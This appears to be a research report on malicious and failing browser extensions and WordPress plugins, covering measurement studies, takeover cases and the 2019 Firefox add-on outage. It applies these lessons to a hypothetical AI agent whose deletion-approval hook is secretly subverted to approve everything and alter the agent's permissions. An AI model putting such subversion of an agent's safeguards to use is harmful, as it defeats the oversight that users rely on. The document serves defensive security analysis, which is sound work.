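Suppose an update to a colour picker adds code that reads the user's browsing history and sends it to an outside server. If an unrelated calendar extension later adds the same functions, the program will group the two updates. Once the researchers know that the colour picker is malicious, they have a reason to examine the calendar extension.

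The program produced 7,419 groups, 21 of which contained malware. The researchers flagged 145 extensions in those groups and confirmed 143 as malicious. Of these, 64 were still in the store and had about 2.5 million users in total.

Two false alarms out of 145 is impressive, but how many malicious extensions the method missed is much harder to know. The researchers read 100 extensions from the other groups and found none that were malicious. That result is consistent with up to about 3% being malicious, or roughly 6,000 extensions across the whole archive.

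The method also can't examine extensions that have had only one version, which made up 57% of the extensions in the archive. It relies on similarities between several malicious updates, so it would probably miss an attack on a single plugin.

A security team could use the same idea on its own plugins, since a deletion hook that starts contacting an outside server would stand out. But an attacker who only wanted the hook to approve every deletion wouldn't need any new functions. To catch that, the team would have to read the change or test whether the hook still stops a deletion.

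### Whether users notice

Pantelaios and colleagues hoped that alert users would warn others, and in the first cases they examined, at least one reviewer had done so. But most extensions had too few reviewers for this to work. About 76% had at most one comment, and only 2,256 had the 50 rated comments that the statistical test needed.

Users often left no warnings about malicious extensions, even popular ones. Only nine of the 143 malicious extensions had comments from real users that suggested something was wrong. One PDF converter had more than 800,000 users but just six ratings, and none of its reviews mentioned malicious behaviour. During a 30-day trial, the researchers found no new malware through comments. In that time, Google removed five of the extensions the researchers had already identified by comparing code.

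Hsu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from star ratings. About 52% of malicious extensions had no ratings. Those with ratings had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for benign extensions. Fake reviews could partly explain the high scores, but Hsu and colleagues doubt they were widespread because so many of the malicious extensions had no reviews.

Bad reviews can be misleading too. Pantelaios and colleagues found that ratings often fell because an update had introduced an ordinary bug. In one case, a developer blamed a wave of negative reviews on competitors, and the researchers found evidence that the reviews were fake.

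Users are also more likely to complain about some kinds of harm than others. Of the 45 malicious extensions that the researchers first found through reviews, 22 replaced or inserted adverts, which users can see, and only two recorded passwords. Less visible malware may have been just as common but less likely to draw complaints. If an attacker subverted a deletion hook, users would have even less to notice, because the only sign might be a prompt that never appeared.

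Some users who did notice a problem would have struggled to fix it. Pantelaios and colleagues describe 13 related extensions, with about 250,000 users in total, that changed the browser's search engine and blocked pages about removing unwanted extensions.

### Copies of extensions that Google had already removed

If users can't spot malware, the store has to. Recognising malware it has already removed should be one of the easier tasks, but there is fairly good evidence that Google was bad at this.

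Moreno and colleagues built a tool that describes each extension by its manifest and the browser functions it calls, converts the description into a list of numbers, and groups extensions whose numbers are close together. The groups in which Google had removed at least one extension for breaking its rules contained 100,957 extensions in total. Google had removed 72% of these, developers had withdrawn 11%, and the remaining 17% (17,021) were still in the store.

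In these groups, 86% of the extensions were classed as republished, meaning that they closely resembled an earlier extension that Google had removed. Some came from the same developers as the removed extensions. Of the developers with several removed extensions, 11% still had at least one suspect extension in the store, although Google's policy is to suspend accounts for repeated violations.

Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions with identical background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023. None of the three had changed in that time. If Google had searched for copies after the first removal, it could have reviewed all nine in January.

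The figure of 17,021 is an estimate, not a count of dangerous extensions. The tool was right about 83% of the time in a test on 220 pairs of extensions. In the 65 largest groups, 83% of the extensions were new-tab programs, most of them closer to spam than to spyware. The researchers reviewed 180 of the suspect extensions by hand, confirmed that each broke a rule, and reported them to Google.

A store also can't safely remove everything that resembles malware. Criminals copy legitimate programs, so the original may look just like the malicious copy. Moreno and colleagues give the example of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet whose code has been reused in malicious extensions. Hsu and colleagues found two extensions with identical code, only one of which was malicious, because the other lacked the permissions the harmful code needed. Similarity is a good reason for a person to review an extension,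 but a store that automatically removed similar extensions might remove the legitimate original.

### Why automated detectors struggle

A detector might also learn what malware looks like in general. In *It's not Easy*, Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025) trained three such detectors on 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 they assumed were benign. One used the extensions' code, another used details such as their permissions, size and reviews, and the third combined the two. In the laboratory, all three were right about 98% of the time.

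The researchers then ran their detectors on 35,462 extensions published or updated in 2023. The combined detector could read 30,004 of these and flagged 2,965 as malicious. At its laboratory false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, it should have produced fewer than 400 false alarms. The other 2,500 or so were very unlikely to all be real malware.

The researchers kept only the 1,131 extensions that all three detectors had flagged. Google had already removed 28 of these as malware. The researchers inspected 200 of the others by hand and confirmed 40 as malicious, which brought the total to 68, with more than 13 million users. They didn't choose the 200 at random, so the one-in-five rate may not apply to the rest.

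The main problem was that extensions change over time. When the researchers retrained the detectors without 2023 malware and tested them on that year's malware, the detectors missed 54% to 79% of it. The laboratory test had been too easy because the training set included malware from the same period as the test. A company that buys a plugin scanner should therefore ask how well it detected malware that appeared after its training.

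In a simulation covering 2022, regular retraining noticeably reduced the detector's mistakes over the year. Each month, the researchers gave it the correct labels for the 15 extensions it had classified with the least confidence. It still performed poorly in some months when the new extensions were very different from the old ones.

Commercial tools did much worse. VirusTotal is a service that checks files with more than 70 security companies' products. Rosenzweig and colleagues submitted all 7,140 known malicious extensions, and only 173 were flagged by at least two products, so VirusTotal missed 97.6% by that standard. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal's records for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware and found that nobody had uploaded 95% of them, so the security companies were seeing few of these files through VirusTotal.

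Some of those apparent misses may be Google's mistakes. Moreno and colleagues examined 90 popular extensions that Google had labelled as malware and VirusTotal had no record of, and they couldn't find a clear reason for the label in 29 cases. Even so, a clean result from VirusTotal is very weak evidence that an extension is safe, and there is little reason to trust it more for an agent plugin.

Three of the 40 malicious extensions that Rosenzweig and colleagues confirmed by hand were ad blockers that sent every address the user visited to a server VirusTotal had listed as malicious. These protective plugins harmed the people who installed them, possibly while still blocking adverts. The three cases don't show what share of ad blockers are malicious, because the researchers didn't check how many were benign.

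The researchers reported all 40 to Google in May 2024. By September 2025, 17 were gone from the store, developers had updated another 17, and six were unchanged.

### What removal labels leave out

Almost all of these studies rely on Google's labels to decide what counts as malware. The labels are useful because Google can investigate an extension more thoroughly than most outsiders, but they are inconsistent.

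Moreno and colleagues found about 2,500 almost identical new-tab extensions, all of which Google had removed. Google had labelled 822 of them as malware, 829 as policy violations and 899 as minor policy violations, but the researchers inspected a sample and saw no meaningful difference in what the extensions did. A malware count based on Google's labels would therefore include about a third of these extensions.

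Large groups like this can distort the totals. In the data from Hsu and colleagues, one developer of new-tab extensions made 1,041 of the 10,426 extensions removed as malware. A year-to-year rise in the count might mean only that someone had found a quick way to make copies.

The researchers also disagree about how often Google gives a reason for a removal. Moreno and colleagues found that 79% of removed extensions had a label showing that Google had taken them down. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, presented in February 2026, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass found no published reason for 72% of removals. Without a reason, researchers can't tell whether Google removed an extension or the developer withdrew it.

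The reason Google gives for removing an extension can also change later. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that had returned to the Chrome Web Store after a removal for malware. For 21 of these, Google had changed the stated reason even though it had removed the extension only once. One extension disappeared and returned several times between 2022 and 2024 without a version change. Google removed it again in July 2024 without giving a reason, and labelled it as malware eight months later.

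Some of the extensions that returned may have been harmless programs that Google had flagged by mistake. Chrome disables an extension on every device when Google labels it as malware, so mislabeling a protective extension could leave all of its users without protection, although Chrome would notify them.

Moreno and colleagues found that Chrome doesn't automatically remove a malicious extension from users' browsers if the developer withdraws it from the store before Google identifies it as malicious. New users can't install the extension, but existing users are still at risk.

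### Malware removed from one store but not another

Microsoft Edge and Chrome are built on the same open-source project, so developers can offer nearly the same extension to users of both. But Microsoft runs its own store and decides for itself which extensions to remove.

Chaudhry and colleagues used Chrome-Stats to match extensions across the Chrome and Edge stores by details such as name and description. They found 79 matched extensions that Google had at some point removed as malware, and compared the code of the Chrome and Edge versions. Microsoft had removed 43 of the 79 Edge versions at some point. But 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, were still available on Edge when the study ended in March 2025. They had stayed there for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome version, and some had received updates in that time.

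The malicious extensions seem to have stayed available more because communication was slow than because they were hard to judge. In December 2025 the researchers told Microsoft about seven extensions that were still malicious and available. Within a day, Microsoft had confirmed that five were malicious and removed them.

The true number is probably higher than 11. Malicious extensions changed their names and their developers' names more often than other extensions, which makes them harder to match across stores. The study also started from malware that Google had caught, so it excluded malware that both stores had missed.

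A company whose employees use several agents could have the same problem with a safety plugin. If an attacker takes over the plugin and one marketplace removes it, copies from other marketplaces may keep running. The security team would have to check every marketplace the company uses instead of relying on a warning from one.

### Extensions that nobody maintains

An extension can fail its users without containing malware, for example by going without updates. Hsu and colleagues found that about 60% of Chrome extensions had never been updated. That figure overstates how many people are at risk, because those extensions had about 2,000 users on average, compared with 31,000 for extensions updated at least once. Some of the extensions that were never updated may also be small, finished programs that need no more work.

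Hsu and colleagues followed 184 extensions that other researchers had found to be vulnerable in 2021. Two years later, at least 78 of them (42%) were still in the store with the same flaw. The true number could be higher, because the researchers assumed that any update had fixed the flaw.

Even developers who update their extensions often leave old code in them. Almost a third of all extensions included a library (a package of code written by someone else) with a publicly known flaw. Among those updated in 2022 or later, the share was still 21%. An attacker can't necessarily exploit a library's flaw through the extension that contains it, so fewer extensions are in real danger. Hsu and colleagues didn't try to measure how many.

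Many extensions also disappear quickly. Only about 60% of those added to the store in 2021 were still there a year later. The main exception was extensions with at least a million users, 95% of which lasted the year. A company that builds a safety process around a little-known plugin may well have to replace the plugin.

These results can show that a plugin is old, but not whether it still works. A protective extension updated last week could fail to block anything, and one last updated four years ago could still work perfectly.

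### Malicious plugins on WordPress sites

The browser studies mostly look at the extensions that stores offer. *Mistrust Plugins You Must*, the WordPress study by Sridhar and colleagues, looked at the plugins installed on more than 400,000 websites. It found 47,337 malicious plugins on 24,931 sites, or about 6% of the sites studied. More than 94% of the malicious plugins were still active.

Studying installed plugins has a big advantage over studying the official directory, because a directory study would miss plugins that site owners got elsewhere or that attackers altered after installation.

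However, all the sites were clients of one backup company, so they may not be typical. Owners who pay for backups might be more careful than most, in which case malicious plugins would be more common elsewhere. But some may have bought backups because they had already been attacked, which would make the rate in this sample higher than average. There is no good way to tell from this sample which effect is stronger, so the 6% is not a reliable estimate for WordPress as a whole.

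This is the most useful design for the company with 1,000 machines to copy. The company has to examine the plugins on the machines themselves, because a list of the plugins its marketplace offers won't show what employees have installed from elsewhere or what has changed since.

### How far the studies can be compared

The researchers counted different things, and each method left out a different part of the problem, so these results cannot be read as a trend over time.

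| Study | What the researchers counted | Main result | What the method could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagpal and colleagues | Malware that Google detected among submissions over three years | 9,523 extensions | Malware that neither Google's experts nor users reported |
| Pantelaios and colleagues | Updates similar to known malicious ones | 143 extensions | Extensions with a single version; unusual attacks |
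| Hsu and colleagues | Extensions that Google had removed as malware | 10,426 extensions, removed 380 days after their last update on average | Malware that Google hadn't caught |
| Moreno and colleagues | Extensions similar to ones that Google had removed | 17,021 suspects still in the store | New kinds of malware; many suspects are only spam |
| Rosenzweig and colleagues | Extensions that three detectors flagged and that Google or the researchers confirmed as malicious | 68 extensions | Malware unlike the training examples; most flagged extensions, which nobody inspected |
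| Chaudhry and colleagues | Edge versions of extensions that Google had removed as malware | 11 extensions still on Edge | Malware that Google hadn't caught; extensions with changed names |
| Sridhar and colleagues | Malicious plugins installed on WordPress sites | 47,337 plugins on 24,931 sites | Sites that weren't clients of the backup company |

Most of these measurements are lower bounds, because researchers can count only the malware that someone has caught. The estimate of 17,021 suspected malicious extensions is the clearest exception, since some of them may be harmless.

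Even as lower bounds, these measurements are enough to show that a plugin can be unsafe despite being in an official store, having a high rating or passing a virus scan. They also make it reasonable to assume that a malicious plugin that survives its first week could go unnoticed for months.

These measurements are much less useful for estimating how likely a particular plugin is to turn malicious. A large share of the malware consisted of low-effort copies that were probably malicious from the start, and a security team is unlikely to choose one of those as a safety control. The team would be more concerned about a good plugin that gets a new owner or a bad update. Pantelaios and colleagues came closest to studying this, but they didn't follow a fixed set of trusted plugins to find out how many turned malicious.

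The researchers also didn't measure how often protective plugins fail. They could start with a set of ad blockers, malicious-site blockers and similar extensions that work on a given day. Each month they would install the current version of each one, test whether it still blocked what it should, and check whether it had begun sending data somewhere new. After a few years they would know what share had stopped working and what share had started acting against their users. They would also need to test users' own copies, which may be out of date or switched off.

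## Case reports of trusted plugins that turned malicious

Detailed reports on individual cases are the best evidence of how trusted plugins turn malicious. A well-documented case can prove that a method of taking over a plugin works and show which checks the malicious version passed. Many of these reports come from security vendors that benefit from the publicity, so independent confirmation matters.

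An attacker can gain control of a plugin by buying it, stealing its developer's account, or breaking into the server that delivers its updates. Sometimes the original author makes the plugin malicious after years of good behaviour.

### The sale of Essential Plugin

Essential Plugin was a collection of more than 30 free WordPress plugins, such as countdown timers and image sliders. Austin Ginder, the founder of a hosting company, reconstructed what happened to it from public records and his customers' backups in Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*.

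| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | After revenue falls by 35–45%, a founder lists the business on Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses |
| Early 2025 | A buyer known only as "Kris" pays a six-figure sum for the whole collection |
| 12 May 2025 | A new WordPress.org account appears under the Essential Plugin name |
| 14–16 May 2025 | The old account makes its last changes |
| July 2025 | Flippa publishes a case study about the sale |
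| 8 August 2025 | The new account publishes its first release, which contains hostile code; the release notes mention only a compatibility check |
| August 2025 to April 2026 | The hostile code lies dormant for eight months |
| 5–6 April 2026 | The attacker activates the code, which starts altering websites |
| 7 April 2026 | WordPress.org permanently closes all 31 of the author's plugins |
| 8 April 2026 | WordPress.org forces a corrected version onto sites that have the plugins |

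In a vulnerability record, Wordfence (2026), a WordPress security company, also attributes the hostile code to the sale. *Protect The Shire* (2026), a post by WordPress.org, does the same and adds that the sellers didn't know what the buyer intended.

The number of sites at risk is much less certain. Press reports repeated the vendor's claim of 400,000 installations. According to MonsterMegs' *WordPress Plugin Backdoor Attack*, WordPress.org's data showed just over 20,000 active installations. The larger figure may include sites that had since removed the plugins.

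Several warning signs preceded the attack. The sale listing and the buyer's background in search-engine, cryptocurrency and gambling marketing were both public. The new account appeared 88 days before the hostile release. That release added 191 lines of code, far more than a compatibility check should need.

WordPress.org was in the best position to notice, since it could see the new account and the new code. But it had no routine check on ownership changes for ordinary plugins and didn't tell users about them. Reviewers examined each new plugin, but *Protect The Shire* says that after publication "you're on your own". Updates went out as soon as a developer released them.

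WordPress.org once had a stricter rule for a few prominent plugins. Owners of "featured" and "beta" plugins had to ask the review team before transferring them, according to WP Tavern's *Plugin Directory Limits Ownership and Committer Changes*. WordPress.org later relaxed the rule, so these owners can now change who may release updates, and the system notifies the review team, as dd32 explains in *Featured plugins can't change committers*.

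In 2017, a buyer paid $15,000 for Display Widgets, a plugin with 200,000 installations, and used it to insert spam into websites. Ginder reports that the same buyer went on to compromise at least nine plugins.

InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* credits Ginder with discovering the Essential Plugin attack, but his account begins with a customer who had already seen a warning from WordPress.org. It is unclear who alerted WordPress.org. WordPress.org closed the plugins about two days after the malicious code became active, but 242 days after its release.

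### Why the forced update did not clean altered sites

An update normally replaces only a plugin's own files. By 8 April, the hostile code had already altered some websites' main configuration files, which belong to the sites rather than the plugin. WordPress.org's corrected version stopped the plugin from contacting the attacker's server but did not change those files, so the code the attacker had inserted there kept running.

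Site owners had little chance of noticing the inserted code, because it showed spam only to Google's search crawler. The list of installed plugins gave no sign of a problem either, because it showed the corrected version.

Ginder found the change on one customer's site by comparing daily backups. The configuration file had barely changed in size for months, then nearly tripled between one backup and the next. An owner without backups would have had to inspect the file by hand.

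An update can repair damage outside the plugin if its author writes it to do so. After the 2024 attack on WordPress.org accounts, corrected versions of most of the affected plugins also invalidated the passwords of administrator accounts that the attacker had created. But the author has to know what the attacker changed, which may differ from site to site.

### Browser extensions that changed owners

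QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching with images, turned malicious much sooner after its sale. According to The Hacker News, its developer published it on 9 October 2025 and listed it for sale two days later. It gained about 7,000 users and a "Featured" badge, which Google gives to extensions it recommends. The owner shown in the Chrome Web Store changed on 1 February 2026, and the malicious update came 16 days later.

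QuickLens kept its original functions after the update, so users had no obvious reason to suspect it. Google had removed it by 2 March, when Underhill (2026) reported the attack in *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*. The hostile version was therefore available for less than two weeks.

The same developer had published ShotBird, a screenshot extension with about 800 users, which received its Featured badge in January 2025. It also passed to a new owner in early 2026 and turned malicious. ShotBird was still in the store when The Hacker News wrote about it. John Tuckner of Annex Security analysed QuickLens, and monxresearch-sec analysed ShotBird. Similarities in the attacks suggest that the same people were behind both.

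The evidence that QuickLens was sold is strong but indirect. Its contact address in the store changed, which could also mean that someone had stolen the account, but a sale is more likely because the extension had earlier been listed for sale.

Annex had spotted that listing in October, four months before the attack, according to HEAL Security. Anyone who checked the store page in early February could have seen the new owner. The malicious version also requested more permissions, according to *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* on the news aggregator Briefly. Chrome doesn't show a warning for every new permission, so users may not have seen one.

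The Featured badges were no help, because Google had awarded them before the extensions changed hands. A company that chose a safety plugin for its badge or reviews would have the same problem, since a buyer can acquire the plugin's reputation along with its code.

An extension can also harm people who never installed it. Krebs on Security (2020) describes Page Ruler, an extension with about 400,000 downloads whose developer had sold it a few years earlier. An employee of a health insurer edited the company's website in a browser with Page Ruler installed, and the extension inserted code into the page. Page Ruler was still in the Chrome store in March 2020, despite several reports that it was spreading malicious code.

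Attackers were still buying extensions in 2026. In August, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) reported a group of malicious extensions. Attackers had built 14 of them and bought the other five from their original developers, according to *19 Chrome- und Edge-Erweiterungen mit Malware verseucht* (Sakis.Tech, 2026). One of the five had about 80,000 installations across Chrome and Edge. The claim that attackers bought the five comes only from Socket, the security vendor Zanki works for.

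### Stolen developer accounts

In June 2024, an attacker got into five WordPress.org accounts and used them to release malicious updates to five unrelated plugins. WordPress.org confirmed that the attacker got in because the account owners had reused passwords from other websites. Wordfence's *Developer Accounts Compromised Due to Credential Reuse in WordPress.org Supply Chain Attack* (2024) estimates that about 35,000 sites could have been affected, though it is unclear how many installed the updates.

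Wordfence dates the first hostile change to 21 June and learned of the attack on 24 June, so detection took about three days. A possible warning sign appeared about four months earlier, when someone used one of the accounts to make a change labelled "recon" (reconnaissance) in a plugin that had not been updated for four years. The plugin had only ten active installations, and Wordfence suspects the attacker was using it for practice.

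The account owners could have noticed these changes, but most of the plugins were abandoned or had received no real updates for years. An abandoned plugin is therefore a risk even if its code has no flaws, because its owner may not notice that someone else is releasing updates. WordPress.org already offered two-factor authentication and email confirmation for each release, but both were optional, and Wordfence suspects that the five owners weren't using them. Attackers have also used a stolen account against a security product, the browser extension of the data-protection company Cyberhaven.

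A similar attack in July 2026 went much better for users. At 8:42 a.m., someone probably using the developer's account added hostile code to Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, a plugin with about 20,000 active installations. An automated Wordfence system found the code at 10:33, and WordPress.org closed the plugin to downloads at 11:09 (Wordfence, 2026). WordPress.org had already begun holding new releases for several hours before distributing them, so the hostile version never went out through its update system. *Automated security review for plugin releases* (Perez, 2026) adds that WordPress.org's own scan had also flagged the release, but such flags did not yet block distribution automatically.

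### A compromised update server

Smart Slider 3 Pro is the paid version of a WordPress plugin for making slideshows, and customers get updates from its maker, Nextend. On 7 April 2026, the same day that WordPress.org closed the Essential Plugin collection, an attacker used Nextend's update system to release a malicious version. Nextend says that version was available for about six hours.

The free version in the WordPress.org directory was unaffected. The more than 800,000 active installations reported by The Hacker News (2026) include both versions, but only Pro sites that updated during those six hours received the malicious code.

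In this case, the attack was visible on some sites. In a support thread started by the user tinpeas, one site owner reported that an automatic update had broken every site where they used the plugin. Another reply described an administrator account that the hostile version had created. Without these side effects, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Checking that the release came from the vendor wouldn't have helped, because it came from the vendor's real server. mySites.guru, which sells site-management tools, points out that a check for Nextend's signature would have accepted it. At the time, Nextend hadn't publicly explained how the attacker got in.

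Smart Slider's *WordPress security advisory* told owners to treat affected sites as fully compromised, and preferably to restore a backup from 5 April or earlier. It also warned that the malware could have disabled or modified security plugins, though it doesn't report any site where this happened. A slideshow plugin has no role in a site's security, but on WordPress it had enough access to turn off the site's security plugins.

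A second case shows that this kind of attack can last much longer than six hours. Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) describes hostile code in paid plugins from ShapedPlugin, apparently added through the company's system for building and distributing releases. Someone reported a problem with one plugin on 21 May, and the problem became public on 4 June. By 12 June the company had fixed one plugin, but Wordfence could still download a hostile version of another from its official update server.

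Wordfence learned of the attack only after a customer noticed an infected site on 10 June. ShapedPlugin's free plugins on WordPress.org were clean. Wordfence suggests the attacker may have avoided them because WordPress.org scans for malware, though the attacker may also have wanted to target paying customers.

### An author who waited

In December 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on a group it calls ShadyPanda. According to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), the group published several ordinary browser extensions, three of them in 2018 and 2019, and attracted users. One extension, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 installations and gained "Featured" and "Verified" status. In mid-2024, an automatic update turned five of the extensions into malware.

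The headline figure of 4.3 million users overstates how well the seven-year wait worked. Malwarebytes' *"Sleeper" browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025) describes all the extensions as turning bad after seven years of normal behaviour. But the five that turned malicious in mid-2024 had only about 300,000 users. The other 4 million users had five Edge extensions that appeared in 2023, too late to have behaved normally for seven years. Koi also noted that the installation counts may have been inflated, according to a summary by Particle News.

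Koi is the only source for most of this, and the other reports repeat its findings. According to Information Age, the publisher of WeTab, the largest of the Edge extensions, disputes the findings and says its own checks found no malicious behaviour. Microsoft told Infosecurity Magazine that it had removed the extensions from its store (*ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*). The removal gives Koi's account some support.

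It is also hard to prove that the group planned the attack from the start. An honest author might have changed their mind, or quietly sold the extensions. This makes little difference to users, because in each case several years of good behavior didn't protect them from the next update.

The browser stores were best placed to notice the hostile update, but it went undetected for about a year and a half. Google says it reviews updates and re-examines published extensions, so Koi's claim that stores check extensions only at submission is too strong for Google's store. Koi also links ShadyPanda to 145 extensions that made money from users' purchases in 2023. The stores had removed many of the group's earlier extensions, but if Koi is right about the link, the same people still had others in the stores, and the stores may have missed the connection.

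Researchers sometimes find hostile code before anyone activates it. In July 2026, the security company Stripe OLT found code to collect users' browsing data in ModHeader, an extension with 1.6 million downloads. The collection was off by default, according to SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026), though the extension was already displaying adverts. How the collection code got into the extension is unknown.

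### Which attacks a seven-day wait would have avoided

Waiting seven days before installing each release would have avoided three of these seven attacks, and possibly a fourth.

| Case | Who controlled the release | Time before discovery or removal | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Responsive Video Embedder | Probably someone with a stolen account | Under 2 hours | Yes |
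| Smart Slider 3 Pro | An attacker in the update system | About 6 hours | Yes |
| WordPress.org accounts, 2024 | Someone with stolen accounts | About 3 days | Yes |
| QuickLens | A new owner | Less than 2 weeks | Possibly |
| ShapedPlugin | An attacker in the release system | Still available after 3 weeks | No |
| Essential Plugin | A new owner | 8 months | No |
| ShadyPanda's five extensions | The original publisher, according to Koi | About a year and a half | No |

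Someone who steals an account may have to act quickly, because the real owner could notice and take it back, but someone who buys a plugin can wait. Seven cases are far too few to establish this as a rule, and ShapedPlugin partly contradicts it. The possibility is still a good reason not to treat a short delay as protection against a hostile buyer.

The cases also can't show what share of plugin sales end badly, because almost nobody writes about a plugin that was sold and stayed safe. *Protect The Shire* reports 78,000 plugins and themes on WordPress.org, but nobody has published how many change hands each year. If three out of 1,000 sold plugins turned malicious, a sale would be a weak warning sign, but if it were three out of ten, a sale would be a very strong one. The record is also missing any hostile code that is still dormant, since such code is usually discovered after it activates.

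### A new owner for the deletion plugin

Suppose the company with 1,000 machines gets its deletion plugin from an independent developer, who sells the plugin to a new owner in January. In February the new owner publishes a release that works correctly but contains dormant code. The security team tests the hook every month by asking an agent to delete a harmless folder, and the prompt appears each time. In October the new owner activates the code, and the hook starts approving every deletion.

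The team would have run eight successful tests on a hostile plugin. Tests like these are good at finding a hook that has stopped working, but they can't find code that stays inactive until it receives a signal. The team would have needed to read the February release to find that code.

When a plugin changes owner, the company using it should decide again whether to use it, as if it came from a new supplier. The company can keep the version it has already approved, find out who the buyer is, and review the next release before installing it. There is usually time for this, because the sale alone doesn't make the approved version dangerous.

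Someone first has to notice that the plugin has been sold. Signs include a new publisher name or contact address, releases from an unfamiliar account, and a sale listing. Any of these may be missing, because a buyer may take over the publisher's whole company and keep using the old account. Reading every release protects the company that uses the plugin even when a sale is secret. Writing the hook in-house removes the risk of a sale, but an attacker could still steal an employee's account.

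Replacing a hostile version after it has run won't necessarily make the machines safe. A hook has its user's full access to files, so it could have changed the agent's own permission settings while it was active. Even if the team pushed a clean version to all 1,000 machines within a day and confirmed that every copy was correct, any changes the hostile hook had made to other files would remain, as such changes did on the WordPress sites after 8 April. The team would have to compare the settings outside the plugin with a trusted copy, or restore the machines from backups made before the February release.

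## Case reports of protective plugins that stopped protecting

People who install a protective plugin may take risks they would otherwise avoid, so they can come to harm when it merely stops working. A hostile slideshow plugin can also do a lot of damage, but nobody relies on it for protection. Five well-documented failures of protective plugins in browsers and WordPress happened in different ways, and three required no attacker.

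### An expired certificate in Firefox

Firefox loads only add-ons (its name for extensions) that have a valid digital signature from Mozilla, the browser's maker. Mozilla introduced this rule in 2015 after serious problems with malicious add-ons. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on the same intermediate certificate, a file used to verify signatures until a set date. The certificate expired at about 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019, and Firefox began disabling the add-ons.

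The signature check failed closed, which is the right response to a malicious add-on. But when it disabled a protective add-on, Firefox kept loading web pages without the protection. Whether a system fails open or closed can therefore depend on the part being examined.

The failure was visible in Firefox's list of add-ons, which showed a message that each one "could not be verified for use in Firefox and has been disabled", according to Mozilla's *Failed to verify & download add-ons*. Users complained on Twitter and Reddit, and Mooney, in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, estimates that 40–50% of Firefox users had add-ons. But one commenter on Mozilla's *Add-ons disabled or failing to install in Firefox* (2019) realised what had happened only when a familiar page filled with adverts. Other users tried to fix the problem by deleting their add-ons, which also deleted the add-ons' data.

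Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once every 24 hours, at different times for different users, so the failure spread gradually. Mozilla first told browsers to stop checking, about six hours after the expiry by Mooney's account, to protect people whose add-ons still worked. It sent out a replacement certificate less than nine hours after it learned of the problem, and most users received it 6 to 12 hours later. Part of the delay came from Mozilla's good security practice of keeping the key it needed offline, which meant an engineer had to drive to the secure site that held it.

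Delivering the fix was harder than making it. Mozilla used Studies, a system for running experiments in users' browsers, because Firefox checked it every six hours and checked the main alternative only every 12 hours, but Studies worked only for people who let Mozilla collect data about their browser use. According to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), some users had to turn data collection on to get the fix, and Mozilla later had to delete data it hadn't wanted. The first fix also missed Android phones, very old versions and some company networks. Mozilla released six new versions of Firefox and eight versions of the fix, the last of them on 24 May.

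Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) found in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that Mozilla had already generated a replacement certificate. The teams that ran the signing system knew the old one would expire, but thought Firefox ignored expiry dates. Mozilla had turned off the expiry check for one kind of certificate after an earlier failure, but Firefox still checked the kind that was about to expire. Nobody had tested how Firefox would behave on a future date.

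Mozilla handled the next expiry better. *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) warned that users of old Firefox versions would lose their add-ons unless they updated. Mozilla later found a bug that affected some older extensions even in up-to-date browsers. One commenter's organisation still used Firefox 51 because several of its applications ran on that version. A program kept at a fixed version can still stop working when something inside it expires.

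An agent framework that checks plugin signatures could plausibly fail in the same way, though this is an inference, not a reported incident. Suppose each of the company's 1,000 machines checks the deletion plugin's certificate once a day, at evenly spread times, and the certificate expires at 1 a.m. By 7 a.m., about 250 machines have lost the hook. If the security team can suspend the check then, the other 750 keep it. Otherwise, all 1,000 will have lost it by 1 a.m. the next day. The team could catch this problem in advance by setting the clock forward on a test machine and asking the agent to delete something, much as Saint-Andre and Miller recommend for Firefox.

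### NoScript and Tor Browser's security levels

The same expiry was more dangerous in Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for anonymous browsing. Tor Browser comes with NoScript, an add-on that can stop web pages from running JavaScript, the programming language that most sites use and many attacks rely on. *NoScript Temporarily Disabled in Tor Browser* (gk, 2019), a Tor Project post, told users that the browser's higher security levels were broken because those levels relied on NoScript.

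A Tor Browser user reported in the bug report *NoScript disabled, fails open!* (cypherpunks, 2019) that JavaScript was running while the security setting was still on high. The list of add-ons showed that NoScript was disabled, but someone who checked only the security setting would have thought they were protected. This matters because some Tor users face serious consequences if an attacker identifies them.

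Tor Browser's users also waited longer for a fix. A user noted in the Tor Project's *Re-enable NoScript after Mozilla bug #1549078* that Tor Browser had Studies turned off, so Mozilla's first repair couldn't reach them. The Tor Project had to build a new version, which it announced in *Tor Browser 8.0.9 is released* (Vigier, 2019) almost three days after the certificate expired. In the meantime, it offered a workaround that turned off a different security feature. Commenters disagreed about whether this trade-off was reasonable.

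HTTPS Everywhere, another protective add-on that came with Tor Browser, kept working. According to a comment under the Tor Project's post, apparently from one of the project's developers, the project got this add-on from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, so that a mistake by Mozilla wouldn't disable it. This is a good example of two controls that could fail independently.

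cypherpunks then proposed that Tor Browser start with JavaScript off and turn it on only after NoScript had loaded. As with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, users would notice a failure because websites would break. In March 2020 the Tor Project took a step in this direction. At the highest security level, Tor Browser itself began turning JavaScript off, so this protection no longer depended on NoScript. The reason was a separate Firefox bug that might have let pages get past NoScript, as Vigier (2020) explains in *Tor browser 9.0.7 is broken*.

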